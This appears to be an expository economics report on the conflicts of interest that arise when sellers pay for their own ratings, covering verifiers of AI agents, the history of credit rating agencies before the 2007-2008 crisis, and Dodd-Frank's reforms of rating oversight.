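Now suppose every verifier reports its results honestly. A translation agent deserves a score of 70, and buyers require 80. Each verifier's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of its scores fall between 60 and 80. The agent passes a single check 16% of the time. If the owner buys five checks and publishes only the best score, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The best of the five scores averages about 82.

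This result depends on the errors being independent. If all five verifiers ran the same scanning software, they would make the same mistakes and the owner would gain nothing from the extra checks. Differences in method count as error here, and score issuers for agents can use any formula they like.

Shopping for a favorable verifier works better for complex products because verifiers disagree more about them. In the table, the true score is always 70 and the pass mark is always 80, and only the size of the errors varies.

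| Standard deviation of errors | One check passes | Best of five passes | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 11% | 76 |
| 10 points | 16% | 58% | 82 |
| 20 points | 31% | 84% | 93 |

Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea to explain why bond ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, and for decades upgrades were more common than downgrades, so the payment model alone can't explain the timing. They argue that ratings became inflated because assets became more complex. An issuer can gain by shopping for a rating only when agencies disagree, and they disagreed more about bundles of mortgages than about plain corporate bonds. Claims about AI agents also vary in complexity. Two verifiers should almost always agree on whether a signature matches a registered key, but they could easily differ by 20 points on how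 reliable a general-purpose assistant is.

Sangiorgi and Spatt note that complexity also encourages inflation. When honest verifiers often make mistakes, a dishonest one can more easily pass off a lie as an error.

Buyers can protect themselves if they know how many scores the seller bought. With errors of 10 points, raising the pass mark from 80 to about 88 cuts the chance that the best of five scores passes back to 16%. But a buyer usually sees one score and can't tell whether the seller bought others. If the buyer demands 88 to be safe, it rejects an honest seller that bought one check and scored 85.

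Shopping for a favorable verdict costs little if the verifier charges only for verdicts that the seller uses, as in Bolton and colleagues' model of bond ratings. Even if every check costs $20, an owner who keeps buying checks until one gives a score of 80 needs about six on average. That comes to roughly $126, which a translator recovers in four sales. An owner can also shop with a single scanner by resubmitting a skill, if the scanner's answers vary between runs.

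Inflation and shopping need different remedies. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, a fee that the seller pays in advance, whatever the verdict, removes the agency's reason to inflate but leaves the seller free to hide bad results. Publishing every rating that a seller has paid for prevents this. Together the two rules give the best outcome the agencies' information allows. But a verifier paid in advance can save effort by testing carelessly, and nobody would pay for its verdicts if they expected that, so somebody also has to check the quality of the tests.

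### Competition among verifiers

Competition has mixed effects on a verifier's reliability. Sangiorgi and Spatt explain that a verifier with rivals has more reason to be careful, because customers can leave if it isn't. But rivals also force fees down, which makes a good reputation less profitable.

The effect on inflation depends on whether *f* or *V* falls by a larger percentage. Suppose a rival forces our verifier to halve its fee to $1,000. If its future profit also halves, to $25,000, the verifier still needs a 4% chance of getting caught (*p*) to stay honest. If the rival takes half of its customers as well, *V* drops to $12,500 and the verifier needs an 8% chance. But if the lower price brings in enough new customers to keep *V* at $50,000, 2% is enough.

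In a version of Bolton and colleagues' model where reputation is simply the next period's profit, competition does not change how much agencies inflate ratings, but it does increase shopping for favorable ones. For example, if a verifier wrongly passes a bad translator 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of two such verifiers passes it is 36%, assuming their errors are independent. Bolton and colleagues conclude that one honest agency serves the market better than two. The exception is when a single agency would inflate ratings but two would be honest, in which case two are better. This happens only when few investors are trusting, and it is more likely when a second rating adds little to the first, because fees are then low.

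Jeon and Lovo consider the question unsettled, and the evidence from bond and insurance ratings is mixed. Their own work suggests why new agencies may not help much. When a new agency has to prove itself quickly, an honest bad rating doesn't help, because the project doesn't go ahead and nobody finds out that the rating was correct. Likewise, if a verifier fails a translator, the translator never gets the job and nobody sees whether the verifier was right. A new verifier can therefore build a visible record only by passing candidates, so it can't credibly promise to be strict. iAgentFi's plan to start with unpaid ratings of agents that already hold money is a sensible way to avoid this problem, since those agents will succeed or fail whatever grade they get.

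### Passes that are worth money whatever they mean

Sellers may pay for a certificate even if it carries no information. Jeon and Lovo mention a result by Lizzeri in which a single verifier sells the same meaningless certificate to every applicant. In the translation example, half of the sellers are good, so a translation from a random seller is worth $20 to the importer (half of $100 minus half of $60). Suppose buyers assume that any seller without a certificate is bad. A seller with a certificate can then charge up to $20, and a seller without one can't sell. Every seller, good or bad, would therefore pay nearly $20 per job for a certificate that the verifier gives to everybody.

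A rule can have the same effect. American regulators have tied what banks may hold to ratings since the 1930s, so a bond rated highly enough for banks to hold sells for more even if nobody respects the agency's opinion. Jeon and Lovo cite Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) for the "regulatory license" view that agencies mainly sell permission to hold a bond. They expect competition between agencies selling such permission to be a race to the bottom.

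Sharif's draft sets a threshold at 60 points, where an agent's limit for one payment jumps from $100 to $1,000. An owner who earns 1% of what the agent spends, and whose agent makes ten payments a day at the limit, would earn another $90 a day once the score reached 60, but nothing more at 61. So the owner would pay for the 60th point even if the score were random.

When customers need a pass from an approved verifier, the verifier has less reason to spend money on testing, because they want the pass and not the information. It also loses less business if it is caught doing poor work, because those customers have to come back anyway. Jeon and Lovo observe that the big credit rating agencies remained very powerful after the financial crisis had ruined their reputations.

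Even if no law sets a threshold, most shopping agents may ship with the same default cut-off score. A seller that slips one point below it would then lose most of its orders at once. Jeon and Lovo describe a similar effect in bond markets, where a downgrade below investment grade forces many funds to sell together. A verifier that knows this will hesitate to downgrade anyone near the cut-off, especially a paying customer.

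### Free copying

Since taking sellers' money can make a verifier less reliable, the obvious alternative is to charge buyers. Bond rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when they switched to charging issuers. According to Jeon and Lovo, they switched partly because fast photocopiers let investors read the rating books without subscribing.

Suppose it costs a verifier $45 to hire a translator for a trial job and mark the result, and 100 buyers would each pay $1 for the verdict. The test is worth doing, since its total value to the buyers is $100. But if 60 of them can get the verdict from somebody who already has it, the verifier collects only $40 and loses $5. It stops testing translators, and all 100 buyers are worse off.

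Signed scores make copying easier than photocopiers did, because the signature stays valid on a copy. A verdict in a public blockchain registry is free to everyone as soon as it appears, which pushes verifiers who post there towards charging the rated party. Making scores expire quickly protects sales a little. For example, Hood's 30-second limit for purchases would force buyers to come back for new scores.

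A verifier's findings can leak even when nobody copies them. If a well-informed agent pays a seller on a public blockchain, others can see the payment and conclude that the seller passed. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out a related problem in bond markets, where prices reveal what informed investors know. A rating agency that sells to investors would like prices to reveal as little as possible. Under the issuer-pays model, the information reaches everyone, which Sangiorgi and Spatt consider an advantage.

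The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. An agent can get around this if it buys thousands of verdicts from the same service and checks how the earlier ones turned out, but not if it buys only one.

### What differs for agents

Volume and speed weaken the deterrent. At a 5% chance of getting caught, our verifier was honest about a single bad applicant. Suppose that eleven bad applicants arrive before any buyer has had time to complain. Passing all of them brings in $22,000. The chance that buyers expose at least one false pass is 43%, which makes the expected loss about $21,600, so cheating now pays. The verifier can lose its reputation only once, and it spreads that loss over eleven fees. (The calculation assumes that one exposure has no effect on the chance of another.)

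High volume also helps buyers notice an inflated score. In the earlier example, a score led the importer's agent to expect good work 80% of the time when the true figure was 50%. Over 20 purchases, the agent would expect 16 good translations. A seller who is right half the time would produce 16 or more only 0.6% of the time, so 20 purchases are enough to expose the score. At an average of $20 each, they would cost $400, but 20 importers who shared their results could learn the same thing for $20 apiece. Honest sharing is hard to ensure, because much of the feedback in agent registries comes from coordinated accounts.

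A translation error can come to light in days, but a hidden flaw in a tool may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. The risk to their reputation should therefore keep translation verifiers more careful than security verifiers, even though a missed security flaw does more harm.

The biggest difference is that an agent with a bad record can often register cheaply under a new name and start with no record. An owner can therefore get around a rule that every score must be public by submitting the same agent under five names and using only the one that passes.

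Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice that such an agent faces. Its reputation brings in business, and the more business it handles, the more it can steal. Suppose it handles $10,000 of clients' money a month and earns 5%, but could vanish with 80% and pay $100 for a new identity. Cheating would gain it $7,900 at once, which is $7,400 more than an honest month, or almost 15 months of fees. If it can rebuild its reputation in three months, it gives up only about $1,500 in fees, far less than it gains. To remove the immediate gain, the agent would have to deposit about $7,400 that it would lose if it cheated. Gatta and colleagues warn that locking up money also makes honest work less profitable, and may lead the agent to put less effort into it.

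A verifier can change its name too, so the $50,000 in the first example is fully at risk only if the verifier can't recover it by starting again. If it could launch a new brand and win back its customers for $5,000, it would risk only $5,000, and the $2,000 fee would be worth taking unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 40%.

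## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings?

Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings for more than fifty years. Critics objected, but for most of that time nothing very bad happened. In the years up to 2007, the agencies gave triple-A, their highest grade, to thousands of bonds backed by risky home loans, and much of that market collapsed. Economists have since compared the ratings with prices, defaults and the agencies' own models to estimate how much of the failure was due to issuers' payments.

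### From manuals to issuer fees

John Moody published his first ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909, in a manual he sold to investors. By the mid-1920s three competitors were also selling ratings to investors, and two of them later merged to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). Issuers paid nothing, so an agency lost little by offending them.

Moody's and Fitch began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed a few years later. The usual explanations are the photocopier, which let investors copy ratings instead of buying them, and the railroad Penn Central's default in June 1970 on short-term debt that investors had thought safe. The default made lenders nervous, so sound companies became willing to pay for an outside opinion that would reassure them.

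In 1975 the SEC wrote credit ratings into its rules so that brokers could hold less capital against safe bonds than against risky ones. A broker could have paid somebody to call any bond safe, so the SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, a category that included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other rules came to depend on the same ratings, and by June 2008 at least 44 SEC rules used them, according to a count cited in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015). Many pension funds and money-market funds could buy only bonds with good ratings, and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with lower ones.

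The official status was worth money in itself. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) describes a test of this by Kisgen and Strahan, who studied the SEC's certification of another agency, DBRS. The prices of bonds that DBRS had already rated moved towards the level its grades implied. DBRS had given investors no new information, so prices presumably moved because of what the grades now allowed buyers to do.

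The fee for rating an ordinary corporate bond was modest. S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500, according to its 2008 disclosures, quoted in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011). A company borrowing $500 million would pay up to $212,500. S&P would consider other terms for issuers that brought it a lot of business, but most companies were one customer among thousands.

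### How home loans became triple-A bonds

To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank puts thousands of home loans into a trust. The trust sells bonds in slices, known as *tranches*, and pays investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. When borrowers default, the lowest slice takes the losses until nothing is left of it, then the next one up does, and the top slice loses money only after all the others are gone. So a pool of doubtful loans can support a large amount of very safe debt. In the deals that Ashcraft and colleagues studied, triple-A bonds made up 82.4% of the average pool of *subprime* loans (to borrowers with poor credit records) and 93.1% of the average pool of *Alt-A* loans (to borrowers with better records but often little proof of income).

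To rate a deal, an agency used a statistical model that took in details of each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. The model simulated many possible paths for house prices and interest rates and estimated the losses on each. The agency then decided how much of the pool had to sit below the triple-A slice to absorb those losses, a cushion called *subordination*. Analysts could adjust the result, for example if they distrusted the lender.

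Banks and agencies therefore argued mainly about the size of the cushion, and rating inflation in this market mostly meant rating too much of each deal triple-A. Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of loans and the agency requires a 15% cushion, so that $850 million sells as triple-A. With a 10% cushion, another $50 million does. If buyers of the lower slices want two percentage points more interest than triple-A buyers, the smaller cushion saves the bank's deal $1 million a year.

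The riskier slices were harder to sell, so banks put them into *collateralized debt obligations*, or CDOs. A CDO buys a pool of bonds or loans, often the middle slices of mortgage deals, and is itself cut into slices. The agencies typically rated 70% to 80% of such a CDO triple-A.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how CDOs were rated. The bank could run the agencies' rating software for free, so it often knew the likely rating before it asked for one. It sent its terms to one or more agencies while its sales staff courted investors. The asset pool was often incomplete, so analysts rated the assets the manager expected to buy. The offering documents usually made the sale conditional on particular grades from named agencies. If an agency objected, the bank could argue with it over the assumptions, change the slices, or pay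 a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

Mortgage deals worked on similar terms. The SEC reported in 2008 that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a breakup fee for its work if it did not. In the notation used above for the dishonest verifier, nearly the whole payment was *f*, the income that depends on a pass.

An example shows how fragile the second round of slicing was. Suppose each mortgage pool has a triple-A slice of 80%, a middle slice of 15% and a bottom slice of 5%. A CDO buys the middle slices of many such pools and sells 70% of its own securities as triple-A. The table shows what happens if every pool suffers the same losses.

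| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the pools' triple-A slices | Loss on the middle slices | Loss on the CDO's triple-A slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 0 | 27% | 0 |
| 12% | 0 | 47% | 24% |
| 16% | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 20% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If only half of the pools lost 12% and the rest lost 5% or less, the CDO's triple-A slice would lose nothing. Its rating therefore depended on how likely the pools were to suffer large losses at the same time. Nobody had good data on that, because American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the Depression.

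### How far the ratings fell

The agencies began cutting ratings in bulk in the summer of 2007. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products in November 2007 alone. Five hundred slices fell by more than ten notches (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus). More than 11,000 of the downgrades they recorded were of bonds that had been rated triple-A. By April 2010, 73% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were rated junk (below BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade). Banks, insurers and asset managers had written down about $520 billion by late 2008, according to a table in the published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

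Holders of triple-A mortgage bonds eventually got most of their money back. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* reports that these bonds had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, and that the subprime ones did particularly well. The paper calls the misrating of triple-A securities "modest". A 2018 summary from the NBER, an American economics research organization, titled *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, says the result challenges the view that the agencies' failure to recognize risk triggered the crisis.

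This is the best defence of the ratings, and it is compatible with the downgrades. S&P's grades measured the chance that a bond would default, not how much investors would recover, so a bond almost certain to lose 2% of its value would be rated junk. Losses were also concentrated in a small share of the securities. But many investors couldn't hold their bonds until 2013, and in October 2009 an index of subprime bonds issued as triple-A in the first half of 2007 stood at about a third of face value. The defence also covers only mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from their middle slices. The table above shows how those CDOs could be wiped out while the triple-A mortgage slices lost nothing.

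### Did standards slip?

Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those issued, containing 12.1 million loans. For each half-year of deals, they built a simple model of mortgage defaults using only data from at least three months earlier, which the agencies could also have had. They then measured how large a cushion the agencies had required for a given level of predicted risk.

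The agencies became stricter until the end of 2004. From the start of 2005 to mid-2007, predicted defaults rose sharply, but the cushions hardly changed. Adjusted for risk, the cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. By comparison, the actual cushions averaged 17.6% for subprime deals and 6.9% for Alt-A deals over the whole period.

A Moody's executive told Congress that the firm had raised its loss estimates and the protection it required against losses by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that protection, not adjusted for risk, had grown, but they dated the growth to before 2005. After that, the loans got worse and the protection didn't keep pace.

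Even so, the ratings were informative. Deals with larger cushions generally had more defaults, so the agencies ranked risks roughly in the right order. But they missed some risks that were visible at the time. Among deals with the same share of triple-A bonds, a 10% higher predicted default rate went with 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals full of loans to people who hadn't documented their incomes did worse than their ratings implied in every year of the sample. That mistake predates the boom, so carelessness explains it about as well as greed does.

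About half of the decline in standards came from slowing house prices. Agencies like to rate "through the cycle", without reacting to every swing in the economy. An agency with no conflict of interest might also have assumed that prices would recover. The other half is harder to excuse, because most of it came from loans that looked riskier on paper. Ashcraft and colleagues call their results inconclusive about incentives, though they point out that standards were falling just when the volume of deals was at its peak. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, told investigators that the firm had developed a model with newer default data and a larger sample of loans, but repeatedly put off using it in 2004 and 2005. He believed it would have required much larger cushions, enough to make the riskiest deals unprofitable for banks.

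### Adjustments to CDO ratings

Griffin and Tang obtained the output of a rating agency's own model, which outsiders rarely see. Their data cover 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 and come from one of the three big agencies, which they don't name. They could compare the amount of triple-A that the model allowed with the amount that the agency approved. Their detailed figures are from the 2009 draft.

The agency approved more triple-A than its model allowed in 84% of cases. The extra triple-A averaged 12.1% of the deal. For the fifth of CDOs that scored worst on the model, the model allowed 42.6% triple-A and the agency approved 69.4%. For the best fifth, both figures were about 85%. CDOs of very different quality therefore ended up with fairly similar shares of triple-A.

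An agency can have good reasons to overrule its model, which might not account for an experienced manager or insurance on the bonds. Griffin and Tang found that these factors didn't explain the pattern. If analysts had been correcting for flaws in the model, the CDOs with big upward adjustments should have held up as well as the others, but they suffered worse downgrades. The published version of the paper, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), reports the same result.

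According to the draft, the agency also applied its own published default standard for triple-A loosely. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4% of the triple-A slices met that standard, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA. Around 1 April 2007 the agency began applying its standard exactly to new deals, but it kept using the looser practice when it reviewed earlier ones. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard from the start, the triple-A slices would have been rated BBB on average, and the CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less in total.

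Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, give more direct evidence on motive by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings division, which handled new business, and the surveillance department, which monitored CDOs after the sale, had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favorable assumptions about the CDOs, and those it treated most generously were more likely to be downgraded later. Because both departments worked for the same firm, differences in skill or data between agencies can't explain the gap. Changes to a CDO's asset pool after the rating didn't explain it either.

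### Bigger clients, better grades

If fees influenced ratings, the clients who paid the most should have received the most favorable ratings. Some clients in structured finance (mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products) were very large, and the ten largest issuers of mortgage securities accounted for 55% to 68% of new deals each year between 2000 and 2006. At the peak, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. An agency that refused to give one deal the rating its issuer wanted risked losing many of that issuer's other deals. A verifier faces a similar risk when one client has ten agents to verify.

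He and colleagues approached the question through prices. If investors suspected that large issuers got soft ratings, they would demand more interest on those issuers' bonds than on other bonds with the same grade. They did so in the boom years from 2004 to 2006. The extra interest that mortgage bonds paid over safe debt was about 10% higher for large issuers. That is 15 basis points, or roughly $97,500 a year on an average slice of $65 million. Outside the boom there was no significant difference. The suspicion was well founded, because by April 2009 the prices of large issuers' boom-time bonds had fallen about 10% further than those of small issuers' bonds. (For the triple-A slices, the gap in price falls did not survive a stricter comparison that allowed for fixed differences between issuers.)

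So some investors weren't fooled, but the discount they demanded seems small compared with what followed. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) reports preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings more closely than was justified by how well the ratings predicted defaults. In Bolton and colleagues' terms, the market still had many trusting buyers.

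Efing and Hau studied the ratings of 672 deals, nearly all of them European, issued between 1999 and 2011, and measured how much business each issuer gave to each of the three big agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. To summarize a deal's grades in one number, they replaced each grade with the extra interest that bonds of that grade usually paid, then averaged across the deal's slices, weighted by size, so a lower score means a better rating. If 90% of a deal has a grade that usually pays 0.3 percentage points extra and 10% has a grade that usually pays 3 points extra, the deal scores 0.57.

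When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the agency's rating of its deals was better by 41% of the average score, after controlling for loan delinquencies, cash reserves, insurance and lasting differences between issuers. The effect held at all three agencies and was larger for complicated deals and during the boom. This doesn't quite prove that agencies gave better ratings in return for business, because an issuer might send more work to an agency that already thought well of its deals. That would be rating shopping, and investors would still see ratings that were too high.

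A cleaner comparison comes from India, where a 2010 rule change made agencies disclose what issuers paid them for other services, such as advice on managing risk. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) compared ratings of the same company in the same year by different agencies, where one had sold it other services and another hadn't. The agency that had sold other services rated the company 0.3 notches higher on average. The more the company had paid, the higher its rating, and the effect was larger near thresholds such as BBB-minus, where regulations and contracts begin to treat a bond differently.

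Companies that bought advice from their rating agency defaulted more often than others with the same grade, and the gap increased with the fees. An agency might have given these companies higher ratings because it learned good things about them while advising them, or because its advice made them safer. But in either case they should have defaulted less often. The agencies kept consulting in separate subsidiaries, which was evidently not enough to prevent the conflict of interest. People in the industry knew about the problem. In 2001 the head of Fitch said that after guaranteeing a company triple-A, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch started selling such advance assessments the next year. Baghai and Becker mention an earlier study of a small American sample in which the size of the fee had no detectable effect on ratings, but its margins of error were wide.

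### Competition and shopping

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch to test whether competition improves ratings, as regulators had long hoped. In the typical industry, Fitch supplied fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. The study compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly. Where Fitch gained ground, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative about bond yields and defaults. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when there was little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

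Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse anyway. To guard against this, Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its share in 1995 alone, which later events could not have influenced. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, went back over the question, allowed in their own way for hidden differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore open, and it is weaker than the evidence on CDOs and large clients. (All three agencies charged issuers, so neither study tests the issuer-pays model itself.)

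In structured finance, the debate is over how competition between rating agencies caused harm. If issuers shopped among honest agencies, a bond with only one rating should be suspect, because the issuer may have hidden a worse one. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, particularly when the rating came from S&P. A study by He and colleagues found that the extra interest investors demanded on lower slices was about 9% higher for those with one rating than for those with three.

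Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that triple-A CDO slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They suggest that the agencies were matching each other, or *catering*. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the quality of the assets in a CDO and how likely those assets were to default together, yet they typically approved triple-A slices of identical size. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency would go beyond what its own model supported to match it. Publishing every rating would address rating shopping, in which issuers use only the most favorable ratings, but would do little about catering.

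Companies also shop for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. Mathias Kronlund's *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that a company's new bonds were more likely to be rated by the agencies that tended to be generous to it, especially when a bond had only one rating. The effect was strongest for complex bonds. Some issuers got the less favorable rating only after the bond had been sold. Investors noticed and demanded higher yields, much as they did with large issuers' mortgage bonds.

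### What the investigators found

Two official inquiries gave the rating agencies a large share of the blame. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called them "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" in 2011. It cited flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, pursuit of market share, too few staff despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, but three of them also included bad ratings among the causes of the crisis.

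Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the commission that banks threatened to take their business elsewhere "all of the time". Another former Moody's executive, Richard Michalek, said the threat tilted the balance against independent judgement even when banks didn't carry it out.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached similar conclusions the same year. It found that the agencies' models lacked enough data on high-risk mortgages, that competition for business had weakened the agencies' standards, and that the agencies were slow to apply improved models to bonds they had already rated. The subcommittee believed the sudden mass downgrades of July 2007 set off the collapse of the market. In one of the emails it published, a banker who had heard that S&P might grade a deal five notches below Moody's warned that this would "kill you resi biz", meaning S&P's income from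 residential mortgage bonds.

The emails are a poor sample. Griffin and Tang point out that the SEC examined more than two million messages and that only a few were embarrassing. Their own evidence is more persuasive because it covers every CDO in the data, not just those discussed in incautious emails.

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 and asked for $5 billion. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, which it paid to the federal government and a group of states. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that its decisions about when to update its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. Moody's settled in January 2017 for about $864 million, also without admitting liability, and acknowledged that it had not followed its published standards for some ratings.

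These were large sums, but they came eight and ten years after the market fell. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and its settlement equaled less than five months of 2007 revenue. A penalty of that size, so distant and uncertain, can't have done much to deter an executive deciding in 2005 whether to approve one more deal.

### How much of the failure came from payment?

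Nobody has divided the losses into a share due to fees and a share due to honest mistakes. The studies of large clients and consulting fees measure how much better some issuers did than others, so they would miss any leniency an agency showed to everyone. The 0.3 notches in India and the 15 basis points on American mortgage bonds therefore probably understate the problem. Ashcraft and colleagues' method picks up a general decline in standards but can't separate greed from a bad forecast of house prices.

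The same agencies also rated corporate bonds for issuers who paid, and those ratings did not collapse in the same way during the recession. So the issuer-pays model was not enough to cause the disaster by itself. Mortgage bonds and CDOs also had a few dominant customers and short track records, and banks could keep changing a deal's design until the model produced the rating they wanted. A manufacturer can't change its business that quickly to get a better rating.

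Griffin and Tang's figures give a rough estimate of how much of the triple-A in CDOs came from the agency's discretion. It accounted for 26.8 of the 69.4 percentage points of triple-A, or about 39%, in the worst fifth of their sample, and almost none in the best fifth. Most of the triple-A in the sample would therefore have existed even if the analysts had followed their model exactly. The model was built on the assumptions that house prices would keep rising and that mortgage pools in different states would not fail together, so following it would have produced high ratings for many bad bonds whoever paid.

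That estimate is probably too low, because fees also influenced the models, as S&P's settlement and Raiter's testimony show. Still, mistaken assumptions probably account for more of the losses than favors to clients do, and payment probably led the agencies to favor issuers when they had a choice. An agency with no financial interest would also have got house prices wrong, but it would have had less reason to delay a better model, and its adjustments would not have favored the issuer 84% of the time.

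## What did the Dodd-Frank reforms change, and did they work?

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, on 21 July 2010. The Act left bond issuers free to choose and pay their own rating agencies. Section 939F could have ended that choice for mortgage bonds and similar products, but it never took effect. Most of the other provisions tried to make agencies more careful while issuers still paid them. In the notation used earlier for a dishonest verifier, the Act was meant to raise *p*, the chance of getting caught, and *V*, the loss that follows, but it did very little about *f*, the income that depends on a pass.

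### Yearly examinations

The SEC began registering rating agencies in 2007, under a law passed the year before. Before that, it recognized agencies but did not really supervise them. Dodd-Frank created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC, which must examine every registered agency at least once a year and publish a summary. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists findings for each year since 2011. The latest report is from April 2026.

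Examiners read the files for a sample of ratings and check whether the agency followed its own procedures. They also look at conflicts of interest, complaints, the work of the compliance officer and several other subjects the Act prescribes. They then send the agency a letter with recommendations, and they can refer serious cases to the SEC's enforcement lawyers. In the round that ended in September 2024, examiners made 25 findings at eight of the ten registered agencies, according to the SEC (2025). The table sorts them by subject.

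| Subject | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating methods and monitoring | 8 | A medium-sized agency left out a required method when it rated one entity, and took about five years to notice |
| Conflicts of interest | 5 | An analyst at a large agency voted on a company's rating while owning its securities |
| Public disclosures | 4 | A large agency's published rating histories omitted many ratings for several years |
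| Confidential information | 3 | Independent directors at a large agency did its business on personal email accounts |
| Complaints | 3 | A small agency left two complaints out of its log |
| Other | 2 | A small agency gave examiners a summary instead of the records they had asked for |

The examiners classed three of these as serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of a rating: the voting analyst, the missing method, and a salesperson's contact with an analyst at a small agency. In the first two cases, the agency itself reported the problem to the examiners. The large agency also held a new vote and eventually dismissed the analyst. This is decent evidence that the agencies now look for their own lapses, which they had little reason to do in 2005.

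However, the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, which leaves a large gap in the examinations. If an agency assumed that house prices would never fall, documented the assumption and applied it faithfully to every deal, the examiners would have nothing to report. The SEC therefore warns that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves. The CDO figures suggest that mistaken assumptions caused more of the crisis losses than favors to clients did. If so, the examiners have no power over the larger part of the problem.

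The examiners' findings are also anonymous. The SEC's report uses labels such as "Large NRSRO #1" and lists the agencies in random order, so an investor can't tell whether the analyst who voted on the rating of his own investment worked for Moody's, S&P or Fitch. An anonymous finding does almost no damage to an agency's reputation, so it adds almost nothing to *V*. Anonymity may make agencies more willing to report their own mistakes, but it leaves the examiners dependent on persuasion. In 2022 they told one small agency that it had rated an issuer without gathering all the material facts. By the end of the 2024 round, it still hadn't fixed its controls.

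### Keeping sales staff away from ratings

In July 2008 SEC staff reported that the big rating agencies' policies still allowed key people in the rating process to discuss fees with issuers. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to stop sales considerations from influencing ratings. In 2014 the SEC amended its conflict-of-interest rule, Rule 17g-5, to prohibit an agency from issuing or keeping a rating if anyone who helped decide it, or develop the method behind it, also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. For many other conflicts, including the issuer's fee itself, an agency only has to disclose the conflict and have a policy for managing it.

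The SEC has enforced the prohibition. In May 2020 Morningstar's rating arm agreed to pay $3.5 million because its analysts had been pitching for business. In November 2022 S&P agreed to pay $20 million because its commercial staff had pressed analysts to keep to the preliminary feedback S&P had given the issuer of a 2017 mortgage deal.

These penalties are small. S&P's parent company reported $3.3 billion of ratings revenue in 2023, after growth of 9%, so $20 million was about two and a half days of its 2022 ratings revenue. Firms also have to pay for lawyers and new controls and deal with bad publicity, which together probably matter more to them than the penalty. Individual salespeople have more to lose than before, because they can now lose their careers over what used to be ordinary client service.

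Examiners still find breaches of this kind. In the 2024 round, a senior employee involved in sales at a small agency talked to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings, and the agency then hurriedly called an unscheduled committee meeting. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings but sent the employee a warning letter.

Sales goals can also influence analysts through the way an agency measures their performance. In 2023, examiners told one small agency that its performance system rewarded analysts for producing ratings as fast as possible, regardless of quality, and seemed designed to serve sales objectives. The agency scrapped the system.

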